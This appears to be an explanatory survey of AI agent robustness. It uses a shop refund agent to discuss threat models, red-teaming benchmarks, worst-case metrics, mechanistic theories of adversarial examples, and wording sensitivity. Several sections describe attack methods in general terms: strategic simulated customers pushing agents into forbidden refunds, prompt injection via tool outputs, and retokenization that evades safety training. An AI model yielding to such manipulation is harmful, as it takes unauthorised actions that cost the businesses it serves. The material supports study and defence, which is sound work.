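# Robustness of AI agents to attack and to small changes of input

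## What an adversarial setting demands of an agent

The robustness of an AI agent is how well its performance holds up when its input changes, whether by accident or through an attack. An agent is a model, nearly always a large language model, that pursues a task over several steps by reading observations and calling tools such as a database search or a payment function. The software around the model, called its scaffold, supplies the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop in which the model acts. A setting is adversarial when someone gains by making the agent fail. Any business that lets an agent move money faces this, because some customers want refunds that the rules do not allow.

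A refund agent for an online shop reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, and then pays the refund, offers an alternative or refuses. Researchers test such agents on *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds only if the database ends in exactly the right state and the agent's replies contain all the information the task calls for.

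An agent's failures can cost money even when nobody attacks it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

### Where the input can change

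The refund agent reads text from the customer, the policy, the earlier conversation and its tools, and any of these can change. One customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan". Staff rewrite the policy. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank, lists versions of an agent made by manually revising the previous version's prompt and tool-use policy. A database update can change "2025-01-15" to "Jan 15, 2025" or reorder the fields of a record. Tools can also return text that an outsider wrote, which allows prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material an agent reads.

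Earlier context can make an agent much more likely to fail under attack, even when that context is harmless. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated shop with 33 tools, where a language model played customers who pressed for things the policy forbade. An agent failed if it took a forbidden action or did not reach the outcome the policy allowed. Across six models, the failure rate averaged 39.3%. When the customer first completed an unrelated, honest task in the same conversation, the average rose to 56.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the most resistant of the six, the rate rose from 28.2% to 42.2%. Length alone does not seem to explain the rise, because two models that faced attacks of similar length without the honest opening failed far less often. Resending the full policy to two models just before the attack did not help.

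### Telling the terms apart

A perturbation is a change to an agent's input or environment that doesn't change the task or its correct outcome. The new date format is a perturbation because it doesn't change the order's age or the answer the customer should get. Both accidents and attackers produce perturbations.

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add two questions that researchers often leave unanswered: whether the attacker chooses the starting input or must alter one given at random, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. The shop normally moves first, by releasing the agent, and attackers can then study it at leisure. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts the goals of attacks on predictive systems into breaking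 availability, integrity or privacy. The same split fits the refund agent, since an attacker may try to clog the service (availability), obtain money the policy denies (integrity) or read another customer's address (privacy).

An attacker's knowledge can affect the result as much as its actions. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated airline customer the agent's policy and a planning stage that decided what to claim and what to leave out. This customer got GPT-4o to take the forbidden action in 70.0% of trials, compared with 42.5% for a customer with the same goals but no strategy. The attackers in TACT-Bench could see neither the policy nor the tool definitions. Both studies assumed that tool outputs were trustworthy, so their results don't show what happens when a tool's output is hostile. A claim that an agent is robust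 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a threat model.

Reliability is broader than robustness. If a customer sends the same refund request five times, word for word, and the agent approves it only three times, the shop cannot rely on the agent, but this is not a failure of robustness because the input never changed. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) treats the two as separate properties, defining reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions" and robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". Rabanser and colleagues instead make robustness one part of reliability, along with consistency, predictability and safety (by which they mean limited harm when the agent fails). Their usage suits agents better because NIST's definition of reliability assumes known operating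 conditions, and an agent that anyone can write to has no fixed list of those. However, they deliberately leave out attacks, so an agent could do well on all their measures and still be deceived by a competent liar.

Adaptability is the ability to keep or regain performance after the correct response changes or fraudsters switch to a new story. If the shop extends its return window from 30 days to 60, for example, the agent must now refund a customer who returns a coat on day 45. An agent that keeps refusing is stable but wrong.

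Distribution shift means that the inputs an agent receives in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. For example, the shop might start selling furniture, and half the messages might then be about sofas that need collecting. These requests are new, whereas a perturbation is an altered version of an old request. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) makes a similar distinction between adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error, and larger shifts of this sort. A shift can happen without an opponent, but an opponent can also cause one by sending a mix of requests that nobody tested.

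Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on data from a chosen task, is in a different category because it changes the agent, not the input. The shop might fine-tune its model on last year's refund conversations. That could help the agent succeed more often on ordinary requests, but whether it also helps against fraud depends on what those conversations contained.

Security and resilience describe the whole system more than the model. In NIST's usage, a resilient system is one that recovers and works normally again after something unexpected goes wrong. Security is the wider term, and covers the means to avoid, withstand and respond to attacks as well as resilience. For example, a shop is more secure if its payment service blocks a second refund on the same order, even though its agent is as easy to fool as before.

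### Average success and worst-case success

Write $s(x)$ for the probability that the agent handles input $x$ correctly, and $D$ for the distribution of requests that ordinary customers send. Average-case performance is the expected success over that distribution:

$$A = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,s(x)\,]$$

For the worst case, let $U(x)$ be the set of changes to $x$ that the threat model permits, with $x$ itself included. The worst-case counterpart takes the lowest success within each set:

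$$W = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\inf_{x' \in U(x)} s(x')\Big]$$

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) defines the same pair in terms of loss, using the largest loss in place of the lowest success. Much of this mathematics was developed for images, where $U(x)$ contains all pictures within a small distance of the original, but it also applies to other kinds of input. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) defines the permitted set for an arbitrary kind of input, and proves that listing the altered inputs is equivalent to listing the operations that produce them. For the refund agent, $U(x)$ might contain every rewording of a message that preserves its meaning.

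Suppose the agent succeeds on 99% of the 10,000 ordinary requests the shop receives each day. In all 100 failures, the customer claims that another employee has already approved the refund, and the agent pays without checking. A fraudster who learns of this weakness will send only requests of that type, and the agent will fail on every one. If such requests grow to 5% of all traffic, the shop's overall success rate falls only to 95%, which the shop may mistake for normal variation.

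The worst-case formula can miss this too. If $U(x)$ contains only faithful rewordings, none of which adds or removes the claim of prior approval, $W$ may also equal 0.99 because the starting points still come from honest customers. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the standard robustness score is still an expectation over the data and gives no worst-case guarantee. When an attacker chooses the starting point, the relevant quantity is the lowest $s(x)$ over every request the attacker can send, which is zero in the example.

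An attacker who knew nothing about the agent and drew at random from ordinary requests would need 100 attempts on average to find a request in the 1%, and would have about a 63% chance of finding one within the first 100. Attackers who can guess where the agent is weak will need far fewer. Once they find a request that works, they can repeat it successfully until the shop changes something.

An agent's security also depends on whether its failures are confined to a fixed group of requests or occur at random. Rabanser and colleagues consider an agent that always fails on the same tasks far more manageable than one that fails anywhere at the same rate, because engineers can find the cause and put guardrails around it. That is reasonable when nobody is looking for the weak spot, but an attacker who finds it can make the agent fail every time, so fixed failures are the worse case until engineers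 have guarded against them. If every request instead carries the same 1% risk, the attacker has no weak spot to target and can only keep trying. Repeated attempts still help the attacker. In the airline tests of Nakash and colleagues, the chance of at least one success against GPT-4o rose from 70.0% with one attempt to 79.2% with two and 83.8% with three.

Robey and colleagues propose an intermediate standard of robustness, under which a model must withstand most permitted changes but may fail on a small share of them, whose size the designer sets in advance. They designed it because training against the worst permitted change tends to lower performance on ordinary inputs. This seems the right standard for accidents, since a rare and harmless typing error does not justify worse performance for everyone. It protects much less well against an attacker who searches for weaknesses, because the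 search leads to the changes on which the model is allowed to fail.

### A changed meaning and a blanket refusal

A reworded request whose meaning has shifted slightly is still a perturbation if the task and the right outcome stay the same. Similar wording doesn't guarantee this. In the airline policy that Nakash and colleagues used, a traveller whose plans have changed may have no claim, while insurance typically covers illness. Changing a few words about the reason can therefore make a correct refusal wrong, and an agent is right to answer the two messages differently. Other cases are less clear. "It doesn't fit" and "I don't like it" differ in meaning, but whether they call for the same outcome depends on the shop's policy, so test designers have to decide the right outcome for each version before running the test.

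A message can fall outside the set of perturbations and still be an attack. A false claim of illness, for example, is a new request, and the right response is to check the claim before acting on it. Gilmer and colleagues therefore place attackers on a scale, from those who can make only undetectable changes to a given input to those who can submit anything. They found no convincing real case that required undetectable changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which is easier than painting a subtle pattern on it. Customers who want an undeserved refund can usually write whatever they like, and a plain lie takes less effort than a search for odd phrasing.

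A robustness figure means little without the agent's clean performance, which is its success rate on unaltered inputs. An agent that refuses every request never gives a fraudster a refund, so its attack success rate is zero. It also does very well on any measure that looks only at whether decisions stay the same. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) defines one such measure as the expected probability that a decision survives small changes of input, and proves that a system's vulnerability to localized attacks cannot exceed one minus that number. An agent that always gives the same answer scores a perfect 1. Defining robustness in terms of success does not fully solve the problem. If a fifth of all requests deserve a refusal, the agent is right 20% of the time however the requests are worded, which is stable but too low for any shop to accept.

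Hashemi Rad and colleagues score agents on both attacks and similar honest requests. In one scenario, the attacker wants a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval, while the honest customer wants the refund put on a gift card already in the account. The agent earns credit for a safe, explicit refusal in proportion to its success on the matched honest tasks, so an agent that refuses the attacker but serves only half of the honest customers gets half a point, and one that refuses everybody gets nothing. When the researchers had a second model check Claude Opus 4.8's actions before execution, the failure rate under attack fell from 28.2% to 25.3%, but the combined score also fell, from 66.4% to 63.7%.

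The opposite mistake is to count every agent failure as a successful attack. If the refund agent makes a faulty tool call and the forbidden payment never goes out, the agent has failed at its task, but the attack has failed too. Nakash and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the agent performs the specific unauthorised action the attacker wanted.

### The requirements that follow

The refund agent, together with the system around it, has to meet five demands.

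1. It must keep working under harmless change. A new date format, a reordered record or an unusual turn of phrase should not alter who gets a refund.
2. It must resist deliberate change, under a threat model that the shop has written down, while it continues to serve honest customers whose requests resemble the attacker's.
3. It must notice trouble. When a customer cites an approval that appears nowhere in the records, the agent should check or pass the case to a person. The shop also needs to watch the agent in use: *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) recommends monitoring in operation precisely because robustness analysis yields incomplete guarantees.
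4. It must limit the damage when it fails. A rule that refunds above $500 need a supervisor caps the loss from any single error. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They also argue that the standard should rise with autonomy. An agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve can afford mistakes that an agent with direct access to the payment system cannot.
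5. It must recover when conditions change. After a policy revision, a new product line or a new type of fraud, performance has to return to its earlier level, and the shop has to reverse the wrong payments and close the gap before other customers learn to use it.

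## Why a tiny change of input can change a model's answer

Most of what researchers know about why small input changes can alter a model's answer comes from programs that label pictures. A picture is a list of numbers, and anyone can change a number by as little as they like. CIFAR-10, a common test collection, holds colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, scaled to between 0 and 1.

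### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

For pictures, researchers can state exactly when a slightly altered input counts as an adversarial example. Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that a network gives to class $c$ for image $x$, and let $c^*$ be the correct class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a successful attack as a change $\delta$ that meets two conditions:

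$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon$$

The first condition is that the network's most probable class is now wrong. The second is that the change is no larger than $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually let each number in the image change by at most 8/255, about 3% of its full range. People often cannot see a change this small, and the definition assumes that it never turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

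Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and keeps labelling correctly under every permitted change. It is the worst-case success $W$ defined earlier, with $U(x)$ containing every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Nobody can try all of those images, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the test images that the network still labels correctly. This count can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it, since a better attack might cause more errors.

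Salvatore and colleagues report a standard network that labels 94.78% of the test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Every image it labels correctly can be changed by 3% or less in a way that makes its answer wrong, and an explanation has to account for why these errors are so close to every correctly labelled image. One of the networks designed to resist attack reaches a robust accuracy of 71.07%.

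### Many small effects that add up

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered an early answer in 2015: networks behave too much like linear functions, and their inputs have a great many numbers. Suppose a classifier computes a score $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$ and answers "cat" when the score is positive. Suppose also that each of the 3,072 weights $w_i$ is either $0.01$ or $-0.01$. An attacker who changes every input by 8/255, and picks each sign to match the weight, shifts the score by

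$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel. The typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

If a picture has a score of 0.5, the attacker can push it down to −0.46 and change the answer. Random noise of the same strength would have to shift the score by about 29 times its typical amount to change the answer, which will practically never happen. A classifier can therefore be very steady under accidental noise and still be helpless against someone who knows its weights. The attacker's advantage over noise is a factor of $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ here, and it would be about 388 for the larger pictures, of 150,528 numbers each, that many modern networks take as input.

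Real networks are not linear, but most are nearly linear over a small enough distance. Over that distance, the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input, acts as the weights do in a linear model. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2016 that found that the boundaries between classes curve little near real images, which supports the linear account.

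The main objection to the linearity explanation, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, is that an attack that takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each, works better than one that takes a single large step. On a truly linear function the gradient is the same everywhere, so the extra steps would not help. Linearity can therefore be only part of the explanation. It also doesn't explain why training should produce a network whose answer depends so heavily on patterns that nobody can see.

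### Patterns that predict well and break easily

Training rewards a network for correct answers, so the network will use any feature (a property of the input it can detect) that helps it predict the label. Some features are shapes such as ears and wheels. Others are faint patterns that go with the right label in ordinary photographs but disappear, or switch to indicating another class, after a tiny change to the image. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues named these faint patterns non-robust features in 2019.

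Their best-known evidence is an experiment with deliberately wrong labels, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists among the facts that any theory must explain. Researchers build a collection of slightly altered pictures, each labeled with a network's mistaken answer. For example, they alter a picture of a dog so that the network calls it a cat, then label it "cat". To a person, every label in the collection is wrong, but a new network trained on it learns to label ordinary, unaltered pictures correctly. The alterations must therefore carry real information about what cats look like to a network.

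A refund agent could pick up a similar habit. If honest customers in last year's conversations usually pasted in their order number with a hash sign, a model fine-tuned on those conversations might learn to treat the hash sign as evidence of honesty. The model would predict honesty well on similar conversations, but could mistake a fraudster who typed a hash sign for an honest customer.

Stevinson and colleagues object that a feature's brittleness depends on how a network stores it relative to the features that decide the answer, so the same feature may be safe in one network and easy to exploit in another. Gorton and Lewis also interpret the experiment with wrong labels differently. They think the altered pictures switch on combinations of useful, overlapping internal features, and that a new network can learn from those combinations.

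### More features than dimensions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. Many researchers treat a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A list of 512 numbers allows at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, and networks often need to store more features than that. As Stevinson and colleagues note, the image classifier ResNet-18 chooses among 1,000 classes using 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) using 4,096. Storing more features than there are dimensions, by letting their directions overlap, is called superposition.

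The overlap has a cost. Let $v_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length one, and $a_i$ the strength with which it is active, so that the activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the intended signal, and the sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur naturally. If 100 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the reading goes up by 1, as if feature $j$ itself were fully present. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear example, with features in place of pixels.

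Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy models that compress 100 made-up features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how rarely each feature appeared, because rare features seldom appear at the same time and so can share hidden units with little interference. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack. The influence also ran the other way, since adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, reduced superposition. Vulnerability dipped when the models stored their features in opposite pairs, so it depends on how features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

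In ResNet-18, a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could show only that training for robustness reduced superposition, which they had to measure indirectly. They trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the network's activations from a few features at a time. It was more accurate for the more robust networks. In the last block of layers, images altered by a many-step attack activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones. A single-step attack hardly raised the number there, which fits the earlier objection to a purely linear account.

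Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of toy model to connect superposition with the features of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi made 30 of the 100 features 30 times larger than the other 70, and counted the 70 weak ones as non-robust. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, a model with ordinary training kept all 100. The design largely guaranteed that adversarial training would remove the weak features, because the attack budget was a tenth of the average size of the whole input. That is several times the largest value a weak feature could take, so an attack could easily swamp any of them. The model was also reconstructing its input and had no labels to predict.

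Stevinson and colleagues ran the cleanest test, on a toy network that had to pick the class with the most evidence in its favour. They recomputed the true answer after every change to the input, so they never mistook a real change of class for an error. When the network had fewer dimensions than classes, the directions representing the classes overlapped, and standard attacks nearly matched those the researchers had derived from the overlaps alone. The cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the directions no longer overlapped, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any strength, because every change that flipped the network's answer also changed the true answer.

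The same experiments help explain why an attack built on one model often works on another. When the data left the arrangement of features free, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced a common arrangement, 98% transferred. An attacker who cannot inspect the target may therefore be able to develop attacks using a similar model.

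The explanation is less complete for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last stage of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and studied attacks that made it mistake one class for another. An attack that made a truck pass for a car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, much as the overlaps among the class directions predicted. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and observed side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten. Attacks still succeeded at ten dimensions, so something other than these overlaps must have caused much of the weakness there. The two-dimensional network was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 58.7% compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not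 necessary, since an attack will exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

### How clean are single neurons?

In late 2026 several researchers argued that networks are tidier inside than superposition suggests. Some neurons, the single units in a network's hidden layers, seem to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, fired for both cat faces and car fronts. Superposition was the leading explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata rejects this explanation for InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers first studied the problem. Cammarata instead blames faults in the architecture and weak tools. Ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer easy to interpret, without changing its size or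 training data. Cammarata also estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features that sparse autoencoders extract. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, added the same name, "John", in two unrelated contexts, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of a Gospel.

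Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that most neurons have one dominant role but some are "genuinely polysemantic", meaning that they have several. They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same increase in loss in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but many more neurons in total, rising from about 14,000 to about 286,000 in the Gemma 3 family. This result concerns how many neurons take part at once and does not test the 90% estimate.

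Clean neurons would weaken the case for superposition in some parts of a network, but they would not remove all interference. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can have several meanings without any superposition, so the two need separate evidence. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream is the shared list of numbers that every layer of a language model reads and adds to. Even if the neurons are clean, 128,000 output directions cannot all be at right angles in 4,096 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues measured interference in that final stage, where the new findings about neurons challenge it least.

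### Too many pictures count as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues compared the pictures that a network would confidently call a cat with those that people would. To sample the network's set, they started with random noise and adjusted it until the network gave "cat" a probability above 0.9. For a standard network, the results still looked like noise to a person.

They then measured how many dimensions such a set occupies. One of their measures, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the sampled pictures along their principal directions:

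$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the pictures vary equally in three directions and not at all in any other, $d$ is 3. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, $d$ was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The gap was wider for larger pictures, where a standard network's set filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, gave equally large sets for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

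The argument linking dimension to vulnerability is about distance. Two random points in a space of $D$ numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared distance of $D/6$, or 512 for CIFAR-10. If one of the points is replaced with a set that extends far enough in $d$ directions, the nearest point in the set can match the other point in those directions, so they no longer add to the distance. Salvatore and colleagues modelled the set as an ellipsoid with effective radius $R$. If $R$ is at least $\sqrt{d/6}$, the average squared distance is about $(D-d)/6$, which shrinks steadily as $d$ grows. If $R$ is smaller, the ellipsoid doesn't reach far enough, which adds a further $(\sqrt{d/6} - R)^2$.

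In the simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for sets of few dimensions to about 50 for sets that filled the space. If the set of pictures the network labels "cat" extends through nearly the whole space of pictures, every picture of a dog is close to one the network labels "cat".

The toy calculation does not fully account for real attacks. A change of 8/255 in every number has a squared length of about 3, well short of the 50 in the toy calculation. The result also depends on $R$, because dimension alone does not determine the distance. A tiny ball, for example, has full dimension but is far from nearly everything. Measurements on real networks are therefore stronger evidence. In those measurements, the squared distance from a random picture to the set fell from about 600 for the sets with the fewest dimensions towards zero for those with the most. Distances from real photographs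 were slightly shorter and followed the same pattern.

Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks of differing robustness. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, although they weren't trained for this. The most robust network still had a participation ratio of about 250. Only a few of the lowest-dimensional sets, such as one network's set for deer, with a ratio of 80, yielded samples that a person could recognise.

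This is a correlation, and the networks differed in training and design as well as in dimension. One network had a robust accuracy of 43.21% even though its sets were still very large, with participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. So a network can become considerably more robust with little of the compression that the theory requires. The threshold of 0.9 may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks typically assign only 60–70% confidence to ordinary pictures that they label correctly, so the inputs that reach the threshold are unusually extreme for them. A stronger test would be to reduce the dimension directly and measure whether robustness increases.

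### Which explanations fit together

Most of these accounts describe different stages of one failure. Small changes to many inputs add up because networks are nearly linear over short distances, and overlaps between features help determine which changes are worth making. Stevinson and colleagues see their work as refining the linear account in this way, and they expect adversarial vulnerability to have several causes.

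The findings on dimension describe the result of such mechanisms. Even the simple linear classifier fits them, because it answers "cat" for everything on one side of a flat boundary, a region that extends in all 3,072 directions. Stevinson and colleagues counted dimensions inside the network and found more interference when there were fewer, while Salvatore and colleagues counted dimensions among the network's inputs and found more robustness when there were fewer. These results are compatible because a linear layer that reduces 3,072 inputs to 10 numbers is unaffected by changes in at least 3,062 directions, so a small space inside the network can go with a very large set of accepted pictures.

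The real disagreement is over non-robust features. Salvatore and colleagues argue that these features cannot be the whole cause, because robust networks compress the entire set of pictures they accept, which goes beyond ignoring a few patterns. That objection is weaker if robust networks lose about as large a share of their features as Elimadi's toy model, which lost 70 out of 100, because losing that many might well compress the whole set. We don't know whether it does, because the toy experiments did not measure the set of accepted inputs and the study of 18 networks did not count features.

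How much capacity a network would lose by being made robust depends on which explanation is right. If superposition is the main cause, the network has to store fewer features, and Gorton and Lewis expect that loss of capacity to be unavoidable. If the cause is a limited number of brittle patterns, a designer might be able to remove those and keep most of the rest.

### What changes when the input is text

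Nearly all of this evidence comes from pictures and toy models, while the refund agent reads text. A customer cannot change every word by 3%, because the smallest edit to text replaces, adds or deletes one character. Even that can reverse the meaning, as when "now" becomes "not". *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes attacks on text as edits to characters, words or tokens, which researchers formalise as a set of allowed changes and a way of searching through them. The limit $\epsilon$ then becomes a rule such as "replace at most three words, each with a synonym".

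Because text is made of discrete tokens, an attacker can't change it by arbitrarily small amounts, but still has many possible changes to choose from. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 50-token message can have a single token replaced in about 6.4 million ways. Most of these replacements produce nonsense or a different request, but the attacker needs only one that works and, as Gilmer and colleagues stressed, seldom needs to hide the change.

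A language model converts every token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be changed as slightly as the pixels of an image. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that altered embeddings usually lose their effect when the attacker has to replace them with the nearest real tokens. The gaps between token embeddings therefore give some protection against attacks copied directly from those used on images. They do not protect against attacks that search for effective tokens directly. Such searches have found prompts that steer language models, sometimes several models with the same prompt.

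Noise that a network classifies as a cat also has a counterpart in text. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) gives examples from children's stories in which a jumble of unrelated tokens made a model predict the next passage better than the real preceding text did. In one, the model's loss on the passage (lower means a better prediction) was 13.47 after the jumble and 18.64 after the real opening. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that exponentially many such sequences exist for any given next token. The examples show that such sequences exist, but not what fraction of possible texts they make up.

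A model's input can change even when every character of the text stays the same. Software normally splits a given string into tokens in one fixed way, but other splits spell the same string. For example, "refund" might be a single token, or "ref" followed by "und". Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, report that models can handle unfamiliar splits to a degree, and sometimes do better with them in word games that depend on individual letters. But two prompts with identical characters can lead to different behaviour, and an attacker who chooses the split can get past a model's safety training. A customer typing into a shop's chat window cannot choose the split, so this finding is more informative about how models represent text than about the danger to the shop. Wolf and colleagues then trained models from three families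 to respond consistently however the prompt was split. The models became more robust to hostile splits but lost some accuracy on standard benchmarks, and whether they also resisted other attacks depended on the training objective.

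## How rewording, format changes and tool errors make agents fail

Researchers disagree about how much harm accidental changes of input do, and the disagreement began with single questions put to language models.

### The dispute over wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model of that time, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The sensitivity persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions. How well a format worked for one model was a poor predictor of how well it worked for another, so a comparison of two models could depend on an arbitrary choice of format.

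Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, traced much of the reported sensitivity to wording to the way answers were scored. They tested seven newer models on six benchmarks, using twelve wordings of the instructions around each question. Earlier researchers had usually compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer option, or searched its reply for an exact pattern. Both methods can mark a correct answer wrong because the model expressed it differently. When scored by probabilities, the open model Gemma-2 got between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the twelve wordings. When a second language model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer in meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 percentage points.

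Human annotators closely agreed with the judge model. Simple, carefully written rules can also work. For mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's. But Hua and colleagues did not rerun the 2023 experiments, so we don't know how much of the 76 points came from scoring.

A steady average can also hide changes on individual questions. The annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve wordings, and the model was either right every time or wrong every time on only 73% of them. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge the figure was 86%, which means that rewording changed whether it was right on seven of the 50 questions. Its overall accuracy barely moved because the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out.

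Hua and colleagues reworded only the instructions, whereas Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded the questions. They tested 13 models on four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that stayed too close to the original wording or failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. Human annotators compared about 1,250 pairs of questions and judged that 92–98% of the pairs asked exactly the same thing.

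Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3, but the same model gave conflicting results on up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases. On one benchmark, a small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, was equally accurate whether the researchers used its results on the original questions or its most common result across paraphrases of each question. But the two results differed for 23% of the questions. Some of those differences were between a wrong answer and no answer, which doesn't affect accuracy, and the rest cancelled out.

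Stronger models were more consistent, but GPT-4.1, one of the strongest tested, still gave conflicting results on 15% of the sets of school mathematics problems and 30% of the sets of obscure factual questions. It dates from April 2025, so current models may do better. Rewording can also lower the average accuracy of small models. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points when the researchers paraphrased the questions.

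The two sides are therefore mostly measuring different things. Average accuracy is useful for choosing between two models, provided the scoring is sound. But a customer sends one message in one wording, and isn't helped if the model succeeds on another customer's wording. For that customer, the more useful number is the share of questions a model answers correctly under every wording tried, which Faghih and colleagues call reliable capability. It estimates the worst-case success $W$ defined earlier, but will be too high if some untried wording would cause a failure.

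Faghih and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, having the model paraphrase the question before answering. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers, but mostly because they less often declined to answer. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. That would be a bad trade-off for an agent that pays refunds. But GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points, with almost no increase in wrong ones.

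### Different results from identical input

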